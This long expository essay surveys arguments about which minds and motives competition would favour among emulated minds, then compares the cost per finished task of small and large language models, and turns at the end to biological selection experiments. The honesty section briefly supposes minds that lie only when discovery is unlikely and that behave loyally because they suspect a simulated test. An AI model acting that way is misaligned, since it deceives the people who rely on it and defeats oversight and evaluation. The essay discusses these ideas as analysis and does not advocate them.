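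Consciousness could also survive because it signals other qualities. Animals and people often display traits that use up resources to prove qualities that others cannot see directly, as a peacock does with its tail. Bostrom considered whether conscious minds might last for this reason and was sceptical, because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its qualities using fewer resources.

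The remaining protection is that owners and customers might insist on conscious workers and pay extra for them. They would need a test for consciousness, and a mind that had learned to talk like a conscious person would be hard to distinguish from a conscious one. In the worst case, which Bayesian Investor mentions, what we value cannot be observed even in principle, and nobody would know whether they had lost it.

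## Arguments about which motivations competition would keep

A mind could keep all its abilities and still lose its interest in everything except work. A motive may take very little computing itself, and it uses resources mainly through what it makes the mind do. An em that loves gardening may be as good at contract law as any other em, but it spends some of its time gardening.

### Values that pay for themselves

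Hanson's 1994 essay predicted that competition would change what ems want as well as what they earn. Hanson argued that human desires for comfort, leisure and friendship helped our ancestors have as many descendants as their conditions allowed. These desires no longer have that effect in rich countries, but biological evolution takes many generations, and the economy changes too fast for it to catch up. Evolution could catch up among ems, because a copy has the same values as its original, and any value that leads to more copies can spread as fast as factories build hardware. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay.

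Hanson expected selection to favour the values that earn a lineage (an original and all its copies) the highest long-run return on its investments, which include new copies, training and even leisure. A lineage that is reluctant to copy itself ends up with a smaller share of the world's wealth, while one that makes copies simply because it likes having them grows faster at first but later falls behind in both wealth and numbers.

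The length of the competition affects which motivations survive. Suppose an impatient lineage puts all its profits into new copies from the start and grows by 10% a year, while a patient one spends two years training its first member, without growing, and then grows by 15% a year. The impatient lineage is still ahead after six years, but the patient one overtakes it in the seventh and is almost twice as large after twenty. If creditors switch off any lineage that is behind after five years, the impatient one survives.

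Hanson expected ems to give up "frills", his word for consumption that adds less to long-term productivity than it costs, but he did not expect them to become as poor as possible. Suppose an em spends 20 cents an hour on a pleasant virtual home and does 30 cents' worth of extra work because of it. The home earns more than it costs, so a lineage that went without it would fall behind its competitors. A second home that costs another 20 cents but adds only 5 cents' worth of work is a frill. Living standards would stop falling once further cuts reduced an em's output by more than they saved.

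Some motives could outlast their usefulness. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest to change, although children would be a poor investment. They offer a fresh perspective, but so can adult ems, who don't need to be raised. Selection is also limited to the values that exist. Early on, the dominant values would be those of the few scanned people willing to work for the least pay. After that, values could change only as fast as people's values shift with age or under extreme conditions. Hanson mentioned drugs and torture as ways to speed up this change, but he did not advocate them and suspected that human values already vary enough to make them unnecessary.

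### The personality of a productive worker

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, who would tend to be conscientious, gritty, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable, as well as married, religious and early risers. They would be workaholics who worked perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day. He expected these traits mainly because people who have them are more productive. Most working ems would also have lived for at least 50 subjective years, and he expected older minds to be more composed, conscientious and agreeable, and to lie less. The ems would be poor too, and Hanson associates poverty with valuing work, order and hierarchy over leisure, travel and variety.

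A trait can correlate with productivity without causing it. For example, married people might do better at work because employers and spouses look for the same qualities. This distinction doesn't matter while the only way to get a productive em is to copy a whole person, since the copy will include the wish to be married. It starts to matter once engineers can adjust one inclination at a time. Hanson's list is therefore a better guide to the first ems than to later ones.

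The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, doubted that even the first ems would be like this. On Econlib (2016), he asked why owners would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. Owners could also threaten their ems with pain. Caplan considered fear a powerful motivator for Stalin's nuclear scientists, who expected to be executed if they took too long to build a bomb. But in *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It), he argued that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners spend nothing on scaring them into compliance.

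Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who need creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly rely on other motives. He granted that ems might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but thought there had been such differences before. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that he had found no reason to think otherwise in dozens of articles on productivity.

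The people Hanson has in mind mostly have a good deal of freedom in how they do their jobs. However, he also expects ems to do most of their work as "spurs", copies that each exist for a single task of perhaps an hour. Initiative that would bring results next month is of little use in a spur, so Caplan's docile worker may be the better choice. But whoever is copied must first have become good at the job, and years of learning probably do require ambition and curiosity.

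### All work and no fun

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a second scenario besides the Mindless Outsourcers, called All-Work-And-No-Fun, in which minds stay conscious but the activities that make consciousness worth having become rare or disappear. His examples include humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. People have a taste for these activities because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but it may not continue to help. The most successful way of life in future might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

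He was not reassured by how much fun humans still have today. If men wanted as many offspring as possible, they would donate to sperm banks as often as they could. Most don't, because human tastes formed under other conditions and humans reproduce too slowly for selection to have corrected those tastes. A population of ems could double within days, so tastes that no longer gave an advantage would disappear much sooner.

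Our distant ancestors danced and told jokes in the conditions that shaped them, so play must have had some use. It may have been a costly signal of intelligence or health, like the peacock's tail, and future minds might stay playful for the same reason. Bostrom doubted this, as he doubted that consciousness would survive as a signal. Many displays in nature attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need. Auditors could replace other displays, much as professional lenders already check a customer's bank statements rather than his watch. Even the displays that survived might not be ones we care about. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for standing at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying their own wealth.

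Auditing works best for qualities that an inspector can define and detect. If inspectors can't detect creativity by examining a mind's file, the mind may have to demonstrate it, and the demonstration might look much like art. Hanson's forecast is still closer to Bostrom's. He expected ems to show off less than humans do, partly because they would be poorer and partly because they would already know each other well.

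Minds that did nothing but work might still enjoy it. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against judging this by how we would feel in their place, because owners could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. They would choose whichever mood got the most work done. Surveys of present-day humans give a weak hint about which mood that is. Worldwide, most people call themselves quite or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, so moderate happiness seems to have been useful to our species. But cheerfulness may have helped our ancestors mainly by making them popular, because it suggested health and good prospects. If so, humans may now be more cheerful than is best for getting work done. Joyful workers might also be more prone to fanciful thinking, and a sullen or anxious fixation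 on avoiding mistakes might suit most jobs better.

Bostrom raised the possibility, without predicting it, that an emulated mind's life could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness is the most productive state, with mountaintop palaces and azure lagoons that cost little to simulate. In the longer run, pleasure and pain might both disappear, because an artificial mind could work from an explicit statement of its goals instead.

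In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander worried that an employer who controlled a worker's reward centre could make any task satisfying, and that the worker might never again want to think about anything else. This would weaken the economic case for leaving workers some life outside their jobs. Part of that case is that miserable workers do poor work, but workers whose reward centres can be adjusted need not be miserable.

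### How much room values take up

Competition might also push minds to share their values. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members would sacrifice themselves for common aims. One advantage of such a group is that it could trust its members. It could test one em exhaustively, by staging situations for it and inspecting its software, and then make any number of copies with the same loyalties. Because experience might change those loyalties, it would soon replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state. The group could also keep a better training method to itself without relying on patents, because none of its members would sell unauthorised copies. Both Shulman and Hanson expected selection to favour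 ems that do not object to being copied or deleted.

Shulman thought superorganisms of some kind could easily come to dominate an unregulated market, because even a modest gain in productivity would let a lineage outbid its rivals for hardware.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suspected that this rests on an unstated assumption that a mind's values are a fairly small file that never changes. Storing values would then take almost no memory. Hanson's 1994 essay assumed for one calculation that an em needs 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. A description of someone's values as long as ten thick books would take up about 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, less than a ten-millionth of that. Anyone who deleted a love of music would do it because of the hours it takes up, not to save so little memory.

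Hanson doubted that values can be separated from the rest of a mind in this way. When the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. Frequently replacing the copies can prevent this, but makes it harder to use what they have learned. A single saved em that does best on average may be worse at each task than an em that specialises in it, and the specialists may be hard to merge into one mind. Evolution has also long adapted people to loyal teams, so making them more loyal still might reduce something else, such as mental agility. Hanson thought that ems could get most of the gains through contracts, property rights and trade, as people do now.

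Shulman's scheme looks strongest for short, standard tasks, where a copy learns little worth keeping. Hanson's objections carry more weight in jobs where experience accumulates. A list of what someone cares about may well take little storage, but applying it takes much more information. A person who values loyalty has to recognise a betrayal, which draws on most of what they know about other people. An engineer could not remove such a value just by deleting a file, so low separability would protect it as it protects an ability. This remains speculation for ems, though researchers can measure whether compressing today's language models changes their dispositions along with their abilities.

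### What rest, curiosity, sociability, caution and honesty earn

The output lost to rest is the easiest to calculate. According to figures from *The Age of Em* quoted by Slate Star Codex, a worker's mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. After an hour, performance is down by 6% and the worker needs a six-minute break. Output averages 97% of the peak during the hour, or 88% including the break. An em that works 12 hours out of 24, breaks included, does about 10.6 hours' worth of peak work a day. An owner who starts a freshly rested copy for each one-hour task gets 97% around the clock, or 23.3 hours' worth, which is 2.2 times as much from the same hardware.

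This agrees with Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Spurs also lose the chance to learn from their tasks, so rest is still worthwhile for workers that need to remember earlier work. An owner can also satisfy a worker's love of holidays cheaply. Slate Star Codex describes a single em that spends every day on holiday and makes a thousand copies each morning, each of which works for 24 hours and remembers a life of leisure.

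Curiosity takes time now and may bring a benefit later. If 1,000 copies each spend 5% of their time exploring, they use the labor of 50 full-time workers. If after a year one of them finds a method that raises everyone's output by 2%, the gain equals the labor of 20 workers a year, and it takes two and a half years to make up for the time spent searching. Ten full-time explorers who found the same method in a year would make up for their time in six months. Owners would thus have a reason to concentrate curiosity in a few minds and do without it in the rest. But Hanson defended mind-wandering because it notices problems, and these are often in the work itself, where a full-time explorer would not be looking.

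Sociability also takes time, and some of what a worker gains from it comes at the expense of colleagues. In defending sociable workers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cited their attention to office politics, which can raise one worker's pay without raising the firm's output. If ems compete for jobs individually, selection will keep a talent for office politics, but an owner who chooses a whole team for its output would prefer a team without it. Hanson expected owners in large labour markets to create and retire whole teams together, with members who socialise almost entirely with each other, in which case friendship would last, but only within the team.

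There is a mathematical argument that competition would favour caution. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that evolution should favour values that are roughly neutral about risk over the long term, and that this seems to imply caring about the logarithm of the return in each short period. Wealth grows by multiplication, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the lineage whose returns have the highest average logarithm almost certainly ends up richest. Suppose a lineage can repeatedly stake part of its wealth on a venture that triples the stake or loses it, with even odds. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, but a lineage that stakes everything each time has a one in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. If it instead stakes a quarter each time, which is the best fixed share in the long run, a success multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a failure by 0.75,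 so one of each leaves it 12.5% richer.

The calculation applies to risks that affect the whole lineage at once. When a thousand copies each gamble separately with a thousandth of the wealth, their results average out, and the lineage does best if every copy is bold. Competition would therefore reduce an em's caution about its own small ventures but keep its caution about dangers all the copies share, such as a flaw in their security.

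An honest worker gives up the profit from successful lies but earns a reputation, which is worth more to a worker with copies. Suppose a fraud brings in $1,000, clients discover one fraud in a hundred, and discovery costs the cheat $20,000 in lost work. The expected loss is $200, so fraud pays for a worker without copies. If 1,000 copies share a name and clients drop them all when they discover one copy's fraud, the expected loss is $200,000. Hanson's 1994 essay similarly proposed that lenders refuse loans to any em whose copies had deliberately defaulted.

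Concern for reputation encourages honesty only where a lie might be discovered, and a lineage close to retirement has little to lose from a damaged reputation. Hanson expected ems to flatter their bosses more than humans do and to criticise them less. He also expected them to be especially loyal in unusual situations, because they would suspect that they were in a simulated test. A mind that lies only when it is safe can earn as good a reputation as one that never lies, though it must use some computing to work out when lying is safe.

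### Taxes, subsidies and a single authority

Motives that use more resources than they bring in could survive if somebody changed the terms of competition. Bostrom first considered stopping minds without such motives from arising, and concluded that society could not do it. Error-checking can ensure that a copy matches its original, but new kinds of mind would still emerge through learning, upgrades and new combinations of modules. Preventing those might require a society in which nothing changes. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves.

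Bostrom wanted to change which minds do well. A ban on outsourcing would stop even the outsourcing that brings the largest gains, so he preferred to tax it and subsidise the kinds of mind we value. For example, if a mind with hobbies costs $1.20 for work that a stripped-down mind does for $1.00, a 10-cent tax on the stripped-down mind and a 10-cent subsidy for the mind with hobbies make them equally cheap. He did not want to eliminate minds without valuable motives, because many would be harmless or useful. He worried only about those that would reduce the resources available to minds with such motives.

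Bostrom doubted that art and friendship would survive just because the people who value them could, in principle, pay for them without a subsidy. Stripped-down minds might become powerful enough to rob the others or get laws passed in their favour, and the descendants of today's art lovers might not share their tastes. The survival of valuable minds in the distant future is also a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

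A country that taxed its most efficient minds would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution for long, meaning a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement. Shulman expected countries to compete in the same way, and thought the competition could be over quickly if economies doubled every few weeks. But he also saw superorganisms as a way to escape this competition. Rival states could form joint inspection teams from copies whose loyalties they had tested, and regularly restore the copies to a saved state so that they could not take secrets home.

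Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and Shulman that his uniform police could enforce either a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Hanson's objections are more practical. He argued that worldwide limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In his 1994 essay he preferred a tax on ems to a ban, but pointed out that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich, and that an especially heavy tax might provoke a revolt. He also saw no reason to expect shared values to hold a whole civilisation together, because they have always been stronger in a team or a firm than in a nation.

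A subsidy also needs a test for the motive it supports. If a government pays minds that love music, every mind has a reason to claim to love music, and the cheapest to run will be those that pass the test without listening to any. Bostrom did not discuss these problems. He argued that a singleton would be necessary if competition leads to the outcomes he described, but he did not claim to know that it does, and he left open which policies to promote now.

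## Calculating when a smaller model is cheaper per finished task

A small language model usually costs less per try than a large one but fails more often, so which one costs less per accepted result depends on the task.

### The price of an accepted result

Suppose a buyer pays c for each try and v to check it, and keeps trying until a result passes. Each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Call the expected total cost K. The buyer always pays for one try and one check. With probability 1 − p the result is useless, and the buyer is back at the start with an expected K still to pay. So K = (c + v) + (1 − p)K, which gives

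K = (c + v) / p

Erol, El and colleagues proposed this measure for language models in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), without a separate term for checking. If a model never solves a task, its cost by this measure is infinite, however little each try costs.

Take a small model that costs $0.02 per try and succeeds 40% of the time, and a large one that costs $0.40 and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Cost of one check | Small model | Large model |
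|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 0.07 / 0.4 = $0.175 | 0.45 / 0.9 = $0.50 |
| $0.284 | 0.304 / 0.4 = $0.76 | 0.684 / 0.9 = $0.76 |
| $1.00 | 1.02 / 0.4 = $2.55 | 1.40 / 0.9 = $1.56 |

A try with the small model costs a twentieth as much as one with the large model, but the small model needs 2.5 tries on average, and the buyer has to check each one. Once a check costs more than about $0.28, the large model is cheaper. A reviewer paid $60 an hour earns $0.28 in 17 seconds, so the large model is cheaper for almost any task that a person has to check.

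Automated checks cost much less. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three of Anthropic's models reviewed proposed code changes. A review cost about 9 cents with Opus (the largest), 3 cents with Sonnet, and half a cent with Haiku (the smallest). At any of these prices, the small model in the example is still much cheaper per finished task if the reviewer's verdict is right.

### Errors that nobody catches

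Often nobody checks the result. The buyer then pays for one try and loses L if the result is wrong, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p)L. This is 0.02 + 0.6L for the small model and 0.40 + 0.1L for the large one, and the two are equal at L = $0.76. The large model costs $0.38 more per try and its success rate is 50 percentage points higher, so each additional success costs $0.76. For the same reason, both models cost $0.76 per accepted result at the earlier tie.

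Few mistakes in paid work cost less than that. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) called L the "price of error" in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They estimated it at $333 for a medical diagnosis, based on the average malpractice payout and the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, but not on the harm to the patient. They concluded that anyone who automates meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available.

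The threshold can be low in practice too. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared a small and a large model on 40 tasks. With one set of instructions, the large model succeeded 26.7 percentage points more often and cost 2.7 cents more per task. Each additional success therefore cost about 10 cents, so the large model was the better buy for anyone who would lose more than that from a failure.

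Most real checks catch some errors and miss others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the share of accepted results that are right. If a checker passes right results with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, the share is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If a checker passes every right result and one in ten wrong results, 87% of the small model's accepted results are right, compared with 99% of the large model's. Even at $0.05 per check, the small model is cheaper only if each error that gets through costs less than about $2.87. More tries do not improve these percentages, because each new try is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warned that imperfect checkers could limit the gains from resampling.

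More checking can help less than expected, or even hurt. In an example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the checker accepts 60% of wrong answers more often than it rejects them. A majority vote over many checks therefore passes all of those answers, and the share of accepted results that are right falls from 56% to 50%. In an experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second round of criticism raised an agent's accuracy from 62.7% to 65.6% and its cost per trial from $0.47 to $0.61. That is nearly $5 for each additional success.

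### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a worker gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step ruins the result, it gets all n steps right with probability r<sup>n</sup>. The last column below shows how many times cheaper per step a 99% reliable worker has to be to match the cost per finished task of a 99.9% reliable one, if checking is free but mistakes show only at the end.

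| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Price advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 92 times |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

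Checking work along the way helps less reliable models. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, but can check its work only after 100 steps, performs an average of 273 steps per finished task. If it can check after every ten steps and redo only those ten, it needs about 111. Splitting up a task therefore makes small models more competitive, as long as the pieces are easy to check.

Real agents do not follow r<sup>n</sup> exactly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure fits the data on software tasks well, with task length measured by how long a human would need. On that assumption, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. But Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they were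 only a sixth to a quarter as long, which fits better with a risk that falls as the agent works. Ord adopted that view in 2026, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). The same paper adds that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the risk never fell within any single task.

Other studies found that agents get worse as they go on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. With constant reliability, it would have completed 33% of the longer tasks. The completion rate for all ten models together fell less, from 76.3% to 50.5%. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Reliability per step rose with the number of parameters, but the correlation was only 0.36,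 so size is only a rough guide to how long a model can work without a mistake.

### Failures that repeat

The formula for K assumes the same chance of success on every task. But a model with a 40% success rate might solve 40% of tasks every time and the rest never, in which case retrying a failed task would not help.

A milder version is enough to reverse the example. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and the small model succeeds on 75% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, so its average is still 40%. With $0.05 checks, an easy task costs 0.07 / 0.75, or about $0.09, and a hard one costs 0.07 / 0.05 = $1.40. The average is $0.75, more than four times the $0.175 from the formula. If the large model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 85% of hard ones, its average cost stays at $0.50. The difference in difficulty raises the small model's cost more because it relies on retries.

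Language models do fail this way. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave two 9-billion-parameter models, small enough for a consumer device, 32 tries at each of 100 command-line tasks. One of them, Tmax-9B, solved 55.1% on a single try. If every task had been equally hard for it, 32 tries would have left almost none unsolved, but 16% remained. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, left 8%.

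*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the correlation between the outcomes of two tries at the same problem, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same outcome). For two Llama 3 models on mathematics problems, it was between 0.4 and 0.6, almost entirely because of differences between problems. Across separate runs of another model on the same problem, the chance of success barely changed. The formula therefore works for a single problem whose success rate the buyer knows, but not for an average over many problems. Zellinger and Thomson criticised Erol and colleagues' *Cost-of-Pass* for assuming independent tries, but it avoids most of this difficulty by estimating the success rate for each problem separately.

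Asking several different small models has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, combining models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.0 to 1.65, whereas independent biases would have allowed a factor of 2.8 to 3.9.

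### Cascades and routers

If a small model is cheap on easy tasks and expensive on hard ones, a buyer can use it only for the easy ones. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. A router chooses a model before any model answers. A cascade lets a cheap model answer first and passes the task to a larger one if the answer looks bad. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou built FrugalGPT, an early cascade for commercial language models. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), FrugalGPT uses a small trained model to score each answer and stops at the first one whose score is high enough.

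For the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, with a perfect check that costs $0.05, the average costs are as follows.

| Strategy | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| Small model until it succeeds | $0.75 |
| Large model until it succeeds | $0.50 |
| Small model once, then the large one | $0.38 |
| Small model twice, then the large one | $0.37 |
| Perfect router | $0.31 |

Trying the small model first is cheaper if its (c + v) / p is lower than the large model's. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) derives a similar rule for users who retry after a failure. But p must be the chance of success on the particular task, given the results so far. In this example, the task is probably hard after one failure, and the probability that it is hard reaches 94% after two, so the small model is worth trying a second time but not a third.

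A router needs to know each model's cost and chance of success on a task before either model attempts it. The small model's own prediction is a poor guide. When Suvarna and colleagues asked models to predict their success from the task description alone, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. A model's internal activity may be more informative. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used it to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model would solve a mathematics problem, before the model wrote anything, and sent the doubtful problems to a larger model. The combination matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.2% and cost 17% less.

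Passing a question from a small model to a larger one wastes money if the larger one fails too. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine confidence scores. Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped when an accurate confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right. It didn't help when the score also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because the cascade then spends money on larger models that fail on the same questions.

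Zellinger and Thomson found that, on very hard mathematics problems, a large model alone usually beat a cascade when an error cost more than $0.10 and waiting cost nothing. Cascades that began with Llama 3.1 405B were an exception. That model did worse than its smaller relative Llama 3.3 70B when working alone, but it was by far the best first model in a cascade because it was better at recognising its own mistakes. It also graded the answers in this experiment, which may have biased the results in its favour.

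A buyer can build a similar ladder from a single model by changing how long it reasons. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, started at the lowest setting and moved up only after a check showed a failure. Across all the models and benchmarks they tested, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Their method assumes a reliable check, as does the table above. Reported savings can also omit the cost of judging answers. *Smart Model Routing* notes that one system's claimed saving of up to 60% does not appear to include the cost of the model that picks among the answers.

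### Measured costs per solved task

Most measurements use the prices that sellers charge, which only approximate running cost, and low-priced models are not always small. Prices per token are an even worse guide to actual cost. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that token prices misranked models' actual costs in about a third of 336 comparisons, partly because some models write far more tokens than others. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but was the weakest model and took 144 minutes per task, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Failed runs also cost 27% more than successful ones, so an estimate based only on successful runs will be too low.

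Erol and colleagues compared the costs of using models from 2024 and early 2025, with a human expert as the fallback when a model was too unreliable. For adding two-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's reasoning model o1. For problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the expected cost per problem was $15.33 with the small Llama model, mostly for the human expert, and $2.03 with o3-mini, another reasoning model. Prices have changed a lot since then, but in newer studies, too, the cheapest model depends on the task.

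*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five low-priced models with Claude Opus 5.5 on 350 tasks and counted the cost of every call. The table shows the best of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with each model answering once. The costs per solved task and the break-even points follow from the paper's figures and the formula for K.

| Tasks | Flash: solved, cost per solved task | Opus: solved, cost per solved task | Opus is cheaper if a check costs more than |
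|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77%, $0.066 | 95%, $0.108 | $0.17 |
| Programming | 99%, $0.013 | 93%, $0.030 | never |
| Office-style workflows in apps | 49%, $0.041 | 93%, $0.105 | $0.07 |
| Command-line tasks | 10%, $3.07 | 43%, $4.46 | $0.18 |

Flash costs less per solved task everywhere if checking is free. But a reviewer paid $30 an hour costs 7 cents for eight seconds and 17 cents for twenty, so outside programming even a brief check by a person makes Opus cheaper. These break-even points are still biased toward Flash, because they assume that it can retry failed tasks with the same chance of success. In the app workflows, a failed try may already have sent a message or changed a file, so the buyer can't simply start again.

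Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of extra tries. In mathematics, Flash wrote three answers and chose one, which raised its score from 46 to 52 of 60 problems and its cost to $0.176 per problem. Opus solved 57 with one try each, at $0.103 per problem. At its seller's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash would have been slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. In programming, each of the five models wrote three programs per task. Running the programs on the public examples identified a correct one in 453 of 500 cases. When the model that wrote the programs chose among them, it submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, often because it returned no usable choice.

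Small models have the same difficulty choosing among solutions to command-line tasks. With 32 tries, Tmax-9B found a working solution to 84% of the tasks that Suvarna and colleagues set, more than the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 solved on one try. But a working solution still has to be picked out of the 32 tries. In a test of this, 32 tries by Qwen3.5-9B included a working solution for 85% of tasks. Tmax-9B picked a working one for 55.4% of tasks and GLM-5.2 for 64.6%, compared with 42% for choosing at random.

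On very long tasks, strong models solve more but can cost far more per success. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis. Each model spent 83% to 99% of its budget on tasks it did not solve. Hunyuan hy4 solved 15 tasks at $19 per solved task, while GPT-6 Astra solved 37 at $838. These prices leave out discounts for text that a model has already processed, so they overstate the cost of long runs.

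The formula for uncaught errors, where L is the loss from an unfinished task, shows when the stronger models are worth the money. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 tasks at an average of $67.60 per attempt, compared with $3.71 for hy4, and is the better choice if L exceeds about $290. Astra, at $397.16 per attempt, is better than Sol only if L exceeds about $5,000. A buyer who needs one of the 22 additional tasks that Astra solved gets little from hy4's low average cost, since hy4 may never solve that task.

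A lower-priced model can still cost less per solved task when consistency is required. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded in all three of its trials. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% of tasks at $2.67 per solved task, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 48.4% at $0.31. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents wrote training tasks for other models, each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, including the cost of rejected work. One agent cost 2.3 times as much as another with a nearly equal score, so some price differences between models have little to do with ability.

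### Which tasks select for small size

Competition should favour small models for tasks that most small models can solve, that a program can check, and that do no damage when an attempt fails. Programming exercises with tests are the clearest measured case. More capable models have the advantage when a small model never solves the task, when people have to check the work, when errors go undetected and are expensive, or when many steps depend on each other with no check in between.

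Many jobs contain tasks of both kinds, so the result may be a mix of model sizes. In the example where the small model gets two tries, it finishes 52% of the tasks, but 69% of the money is spent on the large model and the checks on its work. Counting copies or finished tasks would therefore make small models look more dominant than measuring their share of computing would.

The calculation also gives competing developers a reason to keep certain abilities in their models. A model that recognises its own failures can save its buyer the price of a larger model on every task it gets right, and the example of Llama 3.1 405B shows that this ability can matter more than a higher success rate. Small models are weak at recognising their failures, so a developer who saved computing by removing this ability could lose more on wasted tries and undetected errors than the smaller model saved.

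Cheaper computing can favour larger models. If the price of both models in the first example fell to a tenth while human wages stayed the same, the large model would be cheaper per finished task once a check cost 3 cents, rather than 28, or an uncaught error cost 8 cents, rather than 76. If AI models also do the checking, the cost of a check falls along with the cost of a try, so the small model keeps its advantage wherever the checkers are reliable.

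## Evidence from evolution in genomes, brains and digital organisms

A buyer can use the cost per accepted result to choose between two existing models, but not to predict how minds would change after many rounds of such choices. Biologists have observed selection for fast copying in test tubes and traced the results of selection for lower use of energy and nutrients in oceans and caves, and the ecologist Thomas Ray set up a similar process inside a computer. Most of this evidence concerns genes rather than mental capacities, and the resources involved are energy and nutrients rather than computing. But genes, like mental capacities, take resources to maintain, and biologists can count the ones that have been lost.

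### Selection for speed in a test tube

The Qβ virus infects bacteria and stores its genes in a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. An enzyme called replicase copies the strand. Inside a bacterium, the RNA also has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for parts of the replicase itself. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube that already contained replicase and raw materials, so it no longer needed those instructions. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, gradually cutting the time in each tube to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes. Strands that took long to copy therefore left few copies in the portion moved to the next tube.

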